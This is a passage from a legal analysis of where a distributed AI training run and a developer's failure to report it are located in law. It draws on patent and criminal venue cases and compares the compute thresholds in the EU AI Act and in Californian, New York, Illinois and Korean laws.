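| Benefit | Paris at first, then the EU, California and New York | No change | Where it offers the model |

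Hardware is the easiest of the three to define because a chip has a definite location, although a law still has to say how much of the computation must happen in Texas for the duty to apply. It is also the easiest to manipulate. A developer can avoid a duty in Texas by moving the Texas share of the computation to its other sites, if they have spare capacity, without its customers noticing.

Locating the run by control gives a single answer for the Paris developer, however often the work moves. But that answer depends on what counts as control. In *Decca*, the government controlled the equipment as its owner. In *NTP*, BlackBerry customers had control because they operated their own handhelds, although RIM ran the Relay. A developer that rents chips does not own them, but it decides what they do, so it is closer to the BlackBerry customer than the data-centre operator is. Like the place of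 decision, the place of control is less clear if several offices share the work.

A test based on where users benefit works less well for training than for email or video. The BlackBerry customer and FC2's viewers benefited within moments, but a training run produces nothing for the public until the developer releases the model, perhaps months later. Suppose the Paris developer uses 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train a model that turns out badly, then deletes it. Nobody in California or New York has benefited. At most, the benefit was in Paris, where the developer briefly had the weights. A law meant to get reports before release, when the model has no customers, cannot rely on where customers benefit unless it counts the places where the developer plans to offer the model.

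In the decided cases, control and benefit were also in the same country. RIM's customers controlled their messages and read them in the same country, and FC2's viewers opened the page and saw the comments on the same device. But a developer may direct a training run from Paris and earn most of its money in California. The Federal Circuit did not have to decide whether control or benefit matters more when they are in different countries, and the Japanese judgments do not settle it either.

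### Moving a server and multiplying claims

*Japanese Supreme Court's key decisions on cross-border patent infringement for network-related inventions*, an article in Managing IP, makes the case for looking at substance. It asks whether a competitor whose system clearly infringes a patent when the server is in Japan can escape by moving the server overseas and serving the same Japanese users. The patent owner loses the same customers to the competitor either way. If the server's location were decisive, the competitor could choose whether the patent applied to it. The law firm Jones Day (2025) says that the judgments make this kind of avoidance harder, and that foreign companies can no longer rely on a strict application of the territorial principle.

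The argument is strong when the conduct has the same effect wherever the machines are. If a law requires reports so that a government can prepare for dangerous models, moving the Texas share to Sweden doesn't affect that purpose, as long as Texans can still use the model. But sometimes the machines' location is part of the substance. If a law requires guards and locked rooms to prevent the theft of weights, it makes sense to apply it where the chips are. A court that looks at substance therefore has to ask what the particular law is for, and judges can disagree about that, just as American judges disagree about a statute's focus.

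The main objection is that several states may claim the same run. The United States, Sweden and Japan could each base a claim on hardware, France on control, and the EU and again the United States on benefit. If the owner of matching patents in three countries demanded a licence fee of €1 million in each, the developer would owe €3 million for training one model, unless the courts took account of each other's awards. Other governments notice such claims. The Government of Canada was among those that had filed briefs when the Federal Circuit agreed to revise its ruling on the Relay.

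A test that views conduct "as a whole" is also hard to apply in advance. A company with servers in Nevada has to consider Japanese patents, and it cannot tell from the two judgments what would happen if only one of the three circumstances were missing. The rule for methods in *NTP* is much easier to follow, because a company only has to check whether each step takes place in the United States. But that rule also lets a company avoid liability by performing one step abroad.

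How serious each danger is depends on what the law requires. Overlapping patents can make a developer pay several times, and overlapping bans could make a run unlawful because one country out of five objected. Overlapping duties to report would make the developer send similar documents to several governments. That takes staff time, and it could become a real difficulty if one government required a disclosure that another prohibited. A strict rule about hardware could be worse, because the developer could complete a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP without having to report it to any government.

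## Where a failure to report takes place

Hardware, control and benefit can each be used to locate the training run, but the breach of a reporting law is the failure to report. The Paris developer may use 1.2×10^26 FLOP as long as it sends the report. The run creates the duty to report, and the breach can occur at a different time and in a different place. If the run lasts 120 days at a steady rate, it passes 10^26 FLOP on day 100. Under a law that gave developers 30 days from that point to report, the breach would come at the end of day 130, ten days after the run ended.

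A failure to report is an omission, which is harder to locate than an act because nothing happens. Suppose a babysitter promises to come to a flat in Malmö but stays at home in Copenhagen. We could say that her failure took place in Malmö, where she should have been, or in Copenhagen, where she was. American courts have had to make similar choices when deciding venue, because people accused of failing to act are often far from where they should have acted.

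### A statement due in Washington

In *United States v. Lombardo* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a failure to file a required statement takes place where the statement is due. A 1910 federal law required anyone who kept a foreign woman for prostitution within three years of her arrival in the country to file a statement with the Commissioner General of Immigration within thirty days. The statement had to give the woman's name, where she was living and how she had entered. Prosecutors alleged that Angeline Lombardo had kept such a woman in Seattle and filed nothing. They charged her in the federal district that includes Seattle, but the statement was due at the Commissioner General's office in Washington, D.C.

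The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the crime had not occurred in his district, and the Supreme Court agreed with him on that point. Congress had not defined "file", so the judge looked at the word's history. It comes from the Latin *filum*, a thread, because clerks used to keep papers on a string. He concluded that a person files a document when the official receives it, and that mailing it is not enough. Lombardo's failure to file therefore took place only in Washington, where the official should have received the statement.

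The government had argued that the offence extended across the country:

1. Lombardo could have met her duty by posting the statement in Seattle.
2. When she failed to post it within thirty days, the offence began in Seattle.
3. It continued to Washington, where the statement never arrived.
4. A statute allowed trial either where an offence began or where it ended.

The Supreme Court accepted that some crimes extend over several districts, such as conspiracy or sending an unlawful letter. But it rejected the claim that posting the statement was enough, so nothing had begun in Seattle. The Court added that if posting counted, a defendant could swear that she had posted the statement, and officials could no longer settle the matter by checking their files. It also said that it would be unclear who bore the risk of a slow delivery.

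The court did not rule out a different answer when a duty has no designated place. For example, a father's duty to support his children might be enforceable both where he is and where they are. The court added that Congress could change the law if the result made prosecutions too difficult.

The activity that triggered the duty to report in *Lombardo* took place at a house in Seattle, but that location made no difference to where the failure to report occurred. It is hard to see why a failure to report would have no location when the trigger is a training run spread over Texas, Sweden and Japan.

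Congress later changed the verb in a reporting law to change where the crime of not reporting takes place. A 1949 law required people who sold cigarettes to consumers in other states to "forward" monthly reports to the tax administrator in the buyer's state. The Supreme Court approved a ruling that the crime took place in the seller's district. In 1953 Congress required sellers to file the reports instead. The Senate Finance Committee's *Act to Assist States in Collecting Sales and Use Taxes on Cigarettes* (1955) explains that the purpose was to have trials held in the district of the administrator's office.

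### Refused work and false affidavits

*Johnston v. United States* (1956) was a harder case for the U.S. Supreme Court because three conscientious objectors had openly refused to act in their home districts. Their draft boards had assigned them to work in hospitals instead of serving in the army. Johnston and Sokol lived in western Pennsylvania and had to report to hospitals in the east of the state. Patteson lived in Oklahoma and had to report to one in Topeka, Kansas. Each man went to his local board, refused the work there and never entered the hospital's district.

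Lower courts disagreed about what the men had done. The trial judge in *United States v. Johnston* (1955) accepted that the duty was to report to the hospital, but held that the refusal had taken place in western Pennsylvania. In *United States v. A Patteson* (1956), the Tenth Circuit also treated the offence as a refusal at home. The Supreme Court decided that Patteson and both men from Pennsylvania had committed their crimes where the hospitals were. It stated a general rule for failures to do a required act: "the place fixed for its performance fixes the situs [location] of the crime".

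Justice Douglas, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the men had defied the law at home but would be tried among strangers. He distinguished *Lombardo*, where Congress had specifically made it a crime to fail to act in a distant district. Under his distinction, a law requiring developers to file at a named office would be treated like the one in *Lombardo*.

The difference between refusing and not acting came up again in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Henry Scott* (1970). Scott lived in New York but was told to report for military service in South Carolina. He could have obtained permission to report in New York, and if he had then refused induction there, New York would have been the right place for the trial. Because he did nothing, his crime took place in South Carolina.

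False documents raise a further problem because, unlike a failure to report, they involve someone writing and sending something. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Travis v. United States* (1961), a union officer in Colorado had signed affidavits that he was not a Communist and posted them to the National Labor Relations Board in Washington. Prosecutors alleged that the affidavits were false and twice won convictions in Colorado. They argued that the crime began there, when he posted the documents and lost control of what happened next. Douglas, this time writing for the majority, held that he could be tried only in Washington. The letter might have been lost, and postal rules allowed the sender to recall it. The law also penalised only false affidavits that were "on file with the Board".

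Travis had no duty to file the affidavits; his union needed them only if it wanted the Board's help. The Supreme Court remarked that if filing had been compulsory, the whole process, including the mailing, might have counted as the offence. That remark would be relevant to a false report under a mandatory reporting law.

Justice Harlan and two others would have allowed the trial in Colorado, because the false affidavit was made there. But Harlan thought a missing document was different, finding it difficult to see how someone accused of not filing "does anything at all except at the place where he fails to file". Later practice has moved some way towards his view on false documents. According to *False Statements and Venue*, the U.S. Department of Justice's archived guidance for prosecutors, the government and courts have read *Travis* narrowly, and some courts have allowed trials in the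 place where a defendant posted a false document.

### A deportation case in Brooklyn

Two cases from the 1950s named *United States v. Valenti* support different conclusions. One, an appeals court decision about another false union affidavit, supported the result in *Travis*, and the Supreme Court quoted it with approval. The other treats an omission as happening where the person lives.

Antonio Valenti, an Italian citizen living in Brooklyn, was under a deportation order and had to apply for travel documents, but for most of 1953 he did not. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, which covers Brooklyn, had to decide whether the failure to apply took place in its own district or in the neighbouring one, which had the nearest Italian consulate. The government argued that the crime required a wilful failure, and that Valenti had decided at home not to apply and had held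 to that decision there.

Judge Galston agreed in 1954 that Brooklyn was a proper place for the trial, but for a different reason. The statute required Valenti to make a "timely application" but named no office, so he could have applied to an Italian consulate in any American city. Galston therefore thought it reasonable to say that the failure continued where Valenti was present and lived. He still dismissed the charge, because Valenti had a five-year prison sentence to serve and could not have left the country.

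The government's argument from intention now looks weak, because the Supreme Court wrote in *Abouammo* that it had never used the mental elements of a crime to decide venue. Galston's own reasoning remains stronger because it concerns a duty with no fixed place, a kind of duty the *Lombardo* court had distinguished from the one before it.

Tax cases give only limited further support for the home, since the residence counts in them at least partly because Congress chose it as a place for filing. In *United States v. John T. Clinton* (1978), the Ninth Circuit described failure to file a tax return as an offence either at the taxpayer's residence or at the collection point. The U.S. Code (2017) directs most individuals to file in the district where they live or mainly do business, or at a service centre for that district.

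### Locating the Paris developer's breach

These decisions support an argument about reporting laws that does not mention the machines at all:

1. A reporting law names a recipient and a place for filing.
2. A developer breaches it if the report does not reach that recipient by the deadline.
3. If a law fixes the place for an act, a failure to do the act occurs there.
4. The breach therefore has a definite place, however dispersed the machines are.

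Suppose a federal law required the Paris developer to file a report with an agency in Washington, D.C., and the developer filed nothing. The failure would take place in Washington. This would also be true in the hourly variant, even if the developer had deleted every record of which site did which work. If California, New York and the EU also required reports to offices in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels, the developer would commit four breaches, each in a different city. The court in *Wintersteiger* wanted a place that both parties could identify in advance, and they could easily identify an address printed in the law.

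Suppose a report is due on 30 June, and the developer posts it on 28 June but it arrives on 3 July. If the duty is to file the report, the developer is in breach in Washington from the end of 30 June. The later arrival might reduce the penalty, but it would not change when or where the breach occurred. If the duty is only to forward the report, the developer has met that duty.

The offence of filing a false report can take place in more than one location. Suppose an engineer in Paris falsely writes that the run used 9×10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the agency receives the form in Washington. Under *Travis*, the offence takes place in Washington. Because the report was compulsory, a court might also treat sending it as part of the offence, which would then take place in Paris too. That would not help an American prosecutor, but if the developer's staff had sent the report from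 San Francisco, the prosecutor could have a second district in which to bring the case. The prosecutor would also have to prove the run's true total.

The developer's first premise, that a reporting duty requires a harmful act with a definite place in the territory, is ambiguous because the act could be the trigger (the training run) or the breach (the failure to report). If it is the training run, the premise misstates the law, because the run is lawful and only failing to report it is punishable. If it is the failure to report, the developer's evidence about its scattered data centres is irrelevant.

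### Whether a filing address binds a foreign developer

The defendants in *Lombardo*, *Johnston* and *Travis* were all in the United States, and each court was choosing between American districts. None had to decide whether American law could bind a company in Paris. The location of a breach cannot establish that there was a duty. Otherwise, Luxembourg could order every developer in the world to file a report in Luxembourg City and then accuse any that didn't of an omission on its territory.

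This objection is correct, so the argument from the filing address shows only where a breach occurs once a duty exists. *Nichols v. United States* (2016), which the Seventh Circuit discusses in *United States v. Haslage* (2017), illustrates this limit. Nichols, a registered sex offender, moved from Kansas to the Philippines without telling the Kansas authorities. The Supreme Court held that the federal registration law no longer required him to update his record in Kansas, because the law applied to places where an offender "resides" and he had left. Kansas still had an office where he could have reported, but he had no duty to do so.

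To bind the Paris developer, a state therefore needs a connection to it, such as the developer's establishment in the state or its offer of the model to people there. State criminal laws show how such a connection can work with a rule about omissions. New York's criminal procedure law, published by the New York State Senate, determines the county by where the person had to perform the duty or could properly have performed it, regardless of where the person was. The Delaware Code (2025) covers failures to perform duties under Delaware law that concern domicile, residence or a relationship to a person, thing or transaction in the state. A developer that sold access to its model in Delaware would have a transaction there, wherever it had trained the model.

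Courts have applied similar ideas to parents who kept children away from the person with lawful custody. The Vermont decision *State v. Doyen* (1996) collects several examples, including a Colorado case in which a defendant outside the state had a legal duty to return the children. These cases go beyond choosing a district, since they let one state apply its criminal law to someone in another. They give weaker support for applying a law across national borders, because American states share a constitution and surrender suspects to each other. Still, the child or the custody right provided the link to the state, and the courts did not have to decide where the parent's other conduct took place.

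If a federal reporting law's focus is informing the government, failing to file a report due in Washington might also count as the domestic conduct that the *Abitron* majority required. A court could object that *Lombardo* was about where to hold a trial and that a developer's failure to report from Paris is foreign conduct. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that the duty applies to developers abroad.

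### What the regulator must still prove about the run

The run's location also usually doesn't affect whether a report was due. A developer might object that a prosecutor has to prove facts about the computation, because the duty exists only if the run exceeded the threshold. But the prosecutor usually has to prove only that the developer used more than 10^26 FLOP in total, and perhaps when it passed that figure. Neither fact depends on how much of the computation took place in Texas.

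Courts disagree about whether a failure to report can be prosecuted in the place where the event that triggered the duty occurred. Lena Haslage, who had to register as a sex offender, cut off her monitoring bracelet in Wisconsin and took a train to Spokane, Washington, where she did not register. Prosecutors charged her in Wisconsin. The Seventh Circuit held that this was the wrong district, because her journey was only a "necessary precursor" and the failure occurred in Washington. It gave the example of an offender who moves from Wisconsin to Michigan intending never to register, but returns home the next day. She has committed no crime under the registration law, despite her intention. Similarly, a developer that exceeds the threshold commits no crime if it then reports on time.

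Judge Sykes dissented. For someone convicted under state law, as Haslage was, interstate travel is an element of the federal crime, so she reasoned that the crime began when the journey did. Most appeals courts that have decided the question agree with her. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Stewart* (2021) lists five that allow a trial where the journey began and only one, the Seventh Circuit, that does not.

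If courts applied the majority's approach to a reporting law, prosecutors might be able to choose between Texas, where part of the run took place, and Washington, where the report was missing. Spreading the run would then expose the developer to trial in more districts without removing the breach in Washington. *Lombardo* suggests that Texas would not qualify, since keeping Milos in Seattle was just as necessary to the duty in that case, and Seattle did not qualify.

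The objection succeeds against a law that counts only domestic compute. If a legislature imposed the duty only on runs that use more than 10^26 FLOP inside the United States, the Texas share of 4.8×10^25 FLOP would be too small, so no report would be due and there would be no omission to locate. This result depends on how the legislature wrote the threshold, which could have counted the whole run instead.

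### Reports filed online

The court in *Lombardo* assumed that a report was a paper delivered to an office. A developer that can file through a website may do everything the law requires from Paris, and the agency may store the form on a rented server without knowing where that server is. The uncertainty about server location that troubled the court in *Wintersteiger* would then apply to the regulator's server.

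The Fourth Circuit addressed this problem for a false report in *United States v. Johnson* (2007). Charles Johnson ran PurchasePro, a software company in Las Vegas. Prosecutors alleged that he caused it to file a quarterly report with inflated revenue through EDGAR, the online filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They charged him in Alexandria, Virginia, where EDGAR's servers were. Johnson argued that the form bore the SEC's Washington address, that a regulation required companies to file there, and that he could not have foreseen that the report would go to Alexandria.

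The court held that Alexandria was a proper venue whether or not Johnson could have foreseen it. The securities statute allows a trial wherever any act of the violation occurs, and the false report had gone to Alexandria. The court did not say this was the only possible venue, and Johnson conceded that Washington might be one. A defendant who found Alexandria inconvenient could ask a judge to move the trial.

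This gives prosecutors a good deal of freedom. According to the ABA Journal's *Server location key to jurisdiction in international cases, US Attorney asserts*, the chief federal prosecutor for the district claimed jurisdiction over most securities fraud cases because of those servers. Hagan (2026) criticises a similar prosecution in New Jersey, which relied partly on the fact that the banking system had routed a transfer through a Federal Reserve facility there. Defendants can't control such routing and usually don't know about it.

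The server problem does not arise when a report is missing, because no machine received anything. The court has to ask where the report should have gone. A legislature can settle this by providing that an online report counts as filed at the agency's office, wherever the agency keeps its data. If the law requires only that developers "submit online", a judge might reason as Galston did and place the failure at the developer's home, which for the Paris developer would be France. An American prosecutor could then no longer say that the omission happened on American soil, but could still have a court, because the Constitution lets Congress choose where to try crimes committed outside every state.

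### When the penalty is civil

The constitutional rules on venue don't apply when a regulator seeks a fine or an order to comply, so a legislature can let it sue at its own office, at the developer's or somewhere else. *Lombardo* still matters to whether there was a breach, because a court in a civil case also has to decide whether "file" means sending a report or getting it to the agency. Some statutes, including the one in *Johnson*, use the same venue rule for civil and criminal cases. Courts had already accepted civil securities suits in districts into which a defendant had caused false information to be sent.

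Civil remedies can also produce the missing report, which a conviction may not. The only penalties under the original cigarette law were a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison. The 1955 bill gave federal courts the power to restrain violations, because the Senate Finance Committee noted that they could only punish violations after the fact. In 1974 the government asked a federal court in North Carolina to stop Paul Wayne Morris from shipping cigarettes without first filing the required statement (*United States v. Paul Wayne Morris, A/K/A P. Wayne Morris*, 4th Cir. 1975).

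A legislature can also set a penalty for each day of delay. At €10,000 a day, a developer that reported 40 days late would owe €400,000. The regulator would need to prove the deadline and the date the report arrived. It would not need to show that the failure had spread to any other place, because an omission can continue for weeks at the same office.

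## Whom the compute-threshold laws bind and what they count

A filing address shows where a breach took place only if the developer had a duty to file, which depends on the wording of each law. Most laws with a compute threshold use the size of the training run to identify the developers that must publish safety plans or report accidents, and don't require a report on the run itself. The table compares five laws on four points.

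| Law | What triggers the duties | Who owes them | What ties that person to the state | Does the machines' location matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The provider | Placing the model on the EU market | No |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 | Whoever trained the model or began to | The law names no tie | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in New York | Machines in New York may be enough, but they are not necessary |
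| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | The definitions shared with California name no tie | Not under those definitions |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus criteria about the system's risks | AI businesses | For conduct abroad, an effect on the Korean market or users | Not for conduct abroad |

### The notice to Brussels

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a report on a run. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

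The Paris developer's run uses 10^24 FLOP a day for 120 days, so it passes 10^25 on day 10. But the developer planned the whole run beforehand and knew it would pass, so the two weeks start earlier, and the notice may be due before training begins. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that the provider can also try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

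Under the Act's preamble, "cumulative" computation includes the main run and every other step meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If a developer spent 9×10^24 FLOP on training and another 2×10^24 on having an older model write training text, the total would be 1.1×10^25 and the developer would have to notify the Commission. The Commission's guidelines take the same approach. Nothing in the Act or the guidelines lets a provider subtract computation done outside the EU.

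Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The provider is the party that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A company that only rents out chips is not a provider. So a San Francisco developer that trains in Texas and sells in the EU has to notify the Commission, while a Paris developer that trains entirely in Sweden and sells only in the United States apparently does not.

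That wording leaves unclear when the duty to notify begins. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Suppose the Paris developer finishes the run, decides that the model is poor and deletes it without having notified anyone. It could argue that it never placed a model on the market and so never became a provider. The Commission would answer that Article 52 provides for notice during training or even earlier, which makes little sense if the duty starts only at release. The Commission's reading fits Article 52 better, but Article 2 supports the developer. The same dispute would arise if the run took place in one building.

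### One template in three American states

California, New York and Illinois use "the same core regulatory template", according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California's law, SB 53, came first and was signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A model that took 9.5×10^25 operations in its main run and 1.0×10^25 in later reinforcement learning would therefore be a frontier model, at 1.05×10^26.

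A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or has begun to and intends to use that much compute. Developers owe California three main kinds of document:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and similar facts.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
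- A large frontier developer, one whose revenue together with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

The developer does not have to state in any of these documents how much compute it used or where. If it completes a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP and deletes the model, it does not have to notify California that the run took place. The Paris developer's duties in California arise when it starts such a run, releases the model or discovers an incident.

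SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much compute "the person" has used or intends to use. The law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but has no such rule for their compute, which is a weakness wherever the companies are. Suppose the Paris developer set up separate subsidiaries in Texas, Sweden and Japan, and each trained its own copy of the model and sent the changes to the others. Each subsidiary could say that it had used less than 5×10^25 operations. California's Attorney General would reply that the parent began the training and intended to use the total. That seems right if managers in Paris direct the run, but the wording would leave more room for legal argument than the distance between the data centres does.

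This argument is weaker under New York's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its current form, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. But it also defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably cover the three subsidiaries. It might also cover the contributors to a decentralised run, although a court might not accept that hundreds of strangers who lend their machines to a project are acting in concert.

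The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement with that office before they build, release or run a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state. The statement resembles a business registration. It lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes no information about training runs. The developer must renew it every two years or when the facts change.

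The words "in whole or in part" also appear in the clause that sets the scope of the whole Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such clause. The Paris developer offers its model to people in New York, so it deploys the model there and the Act covers it even with no chips in the state. Moving machines out of New York therefore won't free a developer that still offers its model there. The clause might also cover a developer with no New York customers that did 2% of a run in a data centre in Buffalo, since it would have developed the model partly in New York.

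Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audits apply to developers with revenue above $500 million and start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The Paris developer does not offer its model in Illinois, so an Illinois regulator would have to find some other connection to the developer.

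*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of the template, but under it the states learn little about individual runs, because they wanted to know how companies manage danger and used compute only to decide which companies to ask.

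SB 53 still needs some connection to California to apply, although its text doesn't specify one. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court presumed that the state's statutes do not cover events entirely outside California unless the legislature intended them to. A court could apply the same presumption to SB 53 and limit it to developers that work in California or offer models there. The Paris developer offers models there. A developer in Seoul with no Californian users would have a good defence, whether it trained its model in one building or across several sites.

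### South Korea and conduct abroad

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies the effects principle. Article 4 expressly extends the law to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold that a government decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. The decree also adds criteria about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives or rights. The business responsible must identify and reduce the system's risks, keep a procedure for dealing with accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. As in the American states, the report covers risk management, and the training run matters only because its compute helps determine who must report.

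The Paris developer has no Korean customers, so the Act probably does not cover it. Coverage would be less clear if the developer moved its Japanese work to a data centre in Busan. Article 4 specifies when the Act applies to conduct abroad, but not how much computing in Korea would make the developer's conduct domestic.

### An executive order that asked about buildings

An American rule of 2023 shows what happens when a threshold does depend on place. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports about large AI models and the machines behind them, and it set interim thresholds for three duties:

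1. Companies had to report ongoing or planned training of powerful models. The threshold was 10^26 operations for the model, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.
2. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report where it was and how powerful it was. A cluster counted only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", had fast network links and could together perform 10^20 operations per second.
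3. American cloud companies were to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models. The interim definition required both conditions, a model above 10^26 operations and a cluster of that size in a single data centre.

The first duty depended on the size of the whole run. The second depended on what was in a single building, which makes sense for a rule meant to help the government locate powerful machines. The third combined the two tests, so a foreign customer could avoid it by spreading a run across several buildings.

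Suppose the Paris developer rented all its chips from an American cloud company and finished its run in 20 days instead of 120. If the chips reached 40% of their top speed, the run would need a combined capacity of about 1.7×10^20 operations per second. In one building, those chips would exceed the cluster threshold of 10^20, and the second and third duties would apply. If the chips were divided in the usual shares, Texas would have 6.9×10^19, Sweden 6.1×10^19 and Japan 4.3×10^19. No site would reach the threshold, so neither duty would apply, even though the model would still exceed 10^26 operations.

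The original run would not have met the cluster test even in one building, because completing it in 120 days needs a capacity of only about 2.9×10^19 operations per second.

The Commerce Department proposed regulations for these duties in 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For the first two duties, the proposal covered American citizens, companies organised under American law and people in the United States. A Paris company would probably have fallen outside the first duty because of its nationality, wherever its chips were.

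### The same run counted three ways

A developer that wanted to use geography to avoid the current laws would have to show that those laws count compute by location. If it did, the results for the run in Texas, Sweden and Japan would be as follows.

| Method | Amounts compared with the threshold | EU, 10^25 | California and New York, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By site | 4.8×10^25, 4.2×10^25 and 3.0×10^25 | Every site exceeds it | No site exceeds it |
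| By country | The same amounts, as each country has one site | Sweden's share exceeds it | No country's share exceeds it |
| Whole run | 1.2×10^26 | The run exceeds it | The run exceeds it |

If the developer moved the Swedish and Japanese work to Iowa and Oregon, counting by country would give a different result from counting by site. No site would exceed 10^26, but the American total would be 1.2×10^26. A state that counted only the compute inside its own borders would get a smaller figure, which for California and New York would be zero.

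The EU and California texts both count compute across the whole run. They apply the threshold to the model, through phrases such as "used for its training" and "was trained using". The developer therefore adds up all the compute that went into that model, and no clause limits the sum to one data centre or jurisdiction. In the hourly variant, moving work from Sweden to Texas leaves the sum at 1.2×10^26.

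The presumption that legislatures normally regulate their own territory concerns whom a law covers and which conduct it regulates, not how a court should measure a fact about a model. A lawyer for the developer might still argue that the presumption limits the threshold to compute used in the state. But that count would exempt a San Francisco company that trained entirely in Texas, even though the California legislature plainly had local developers in mind.

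The developer would find the European threshold hard to avoid even if it won this argument. If the Commission counted compute site by site, the developer would need to divide the work equally among twelve sites. Each would do exactly 10^25 operations, which is not "greater than" the threshold. If the Commission counted only compute inside the EU, the developer could move the Swedish work to Norway. Either plan would be expensive and would depend on a reading that the Act's wording does not support.

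### Objections from other governments

Counting the whole run means counting work done in other countries, whose governments may object. The EU had a similar dispute when its emissions trading system once required airlines to surrender permits for the whole of any flight to or from an EU airport. American airlines pointed out that only about 9% of the emissions from a flight between San Francisco and London occurred in EU airspace.

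The Court of Justice upheld the system in *Air Transport Association of America* (2011). It reasoned that an aircraft on the ground at an EU airport is fully subject to EU law, so the EU could require permits for the whole journey as a condition of landing there. The AI Act relies on a similar connection, since a provider that chooses to sell in the EU must give figures for the whole training run.

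The EU won in court but then gave way to foreign opposition. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply, and China also objected. The EU then suspended the rule for flights to and from places outside Europe, although international law did not require it to. A duty to notify should provoke less resistance than a charge for emissions over Canada, but the European rules for systemic-risk models also include testing and security duties, which cost much more than filing a notification.

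California has its own precedent for using worldwide totals, in the way it used to tax multinational groups. It took a group's worldwide income and assigned the state a share based on the group's property, payroll and sales there. Foreign governments protested, and the British Parliament authorised retaliation, but the US Supreme Court upheld the method in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994). Barclays had complained about the cost of compiling worldwide accounts, and the court noted that California accepted reasonable approximations. A worldwide total for one training run is much easier to produce than worldwide accounts. The analogy is incomplete because California taxed only a share of the income, whereas a developer above the threshold owes all the duties.

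### Whether a state can regulate a national industry

American states face a constitutional limit that the EU does not. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, bars states from favouring local businesses and can invalidate a neutral law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

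Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argued that AI bills in California and New York risked violating the Commerce Clause because their costs outside the state outweighed their benefits within it. They wrote for the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, a few weeks before SB 53 became law. Their complaint has some force for a developer that must learn three slightly different sets of deadlines. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

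The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the challenge difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork that Californians ate. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The court rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has practical effects elsewhere. It distinguished older cases about laws that directly regulated out-of-state deals between people with no connection to the state.

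A model trained in Texas and sold in California is in much the same legal position as pork from a pig raised in Iowa, whose sale California may regulate under *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, and a company can publish one framework for all its models. The law would be harder to defend if applied to a developer that neither works in California nor offers anything there. MultiState suggests that New York's scope clause could help the RAISE Act survive a Commerce Clause challenge, because the clause limits the law to models with some connection to New York. California's courts could reach the same result by reading a similar limit into SB 53.

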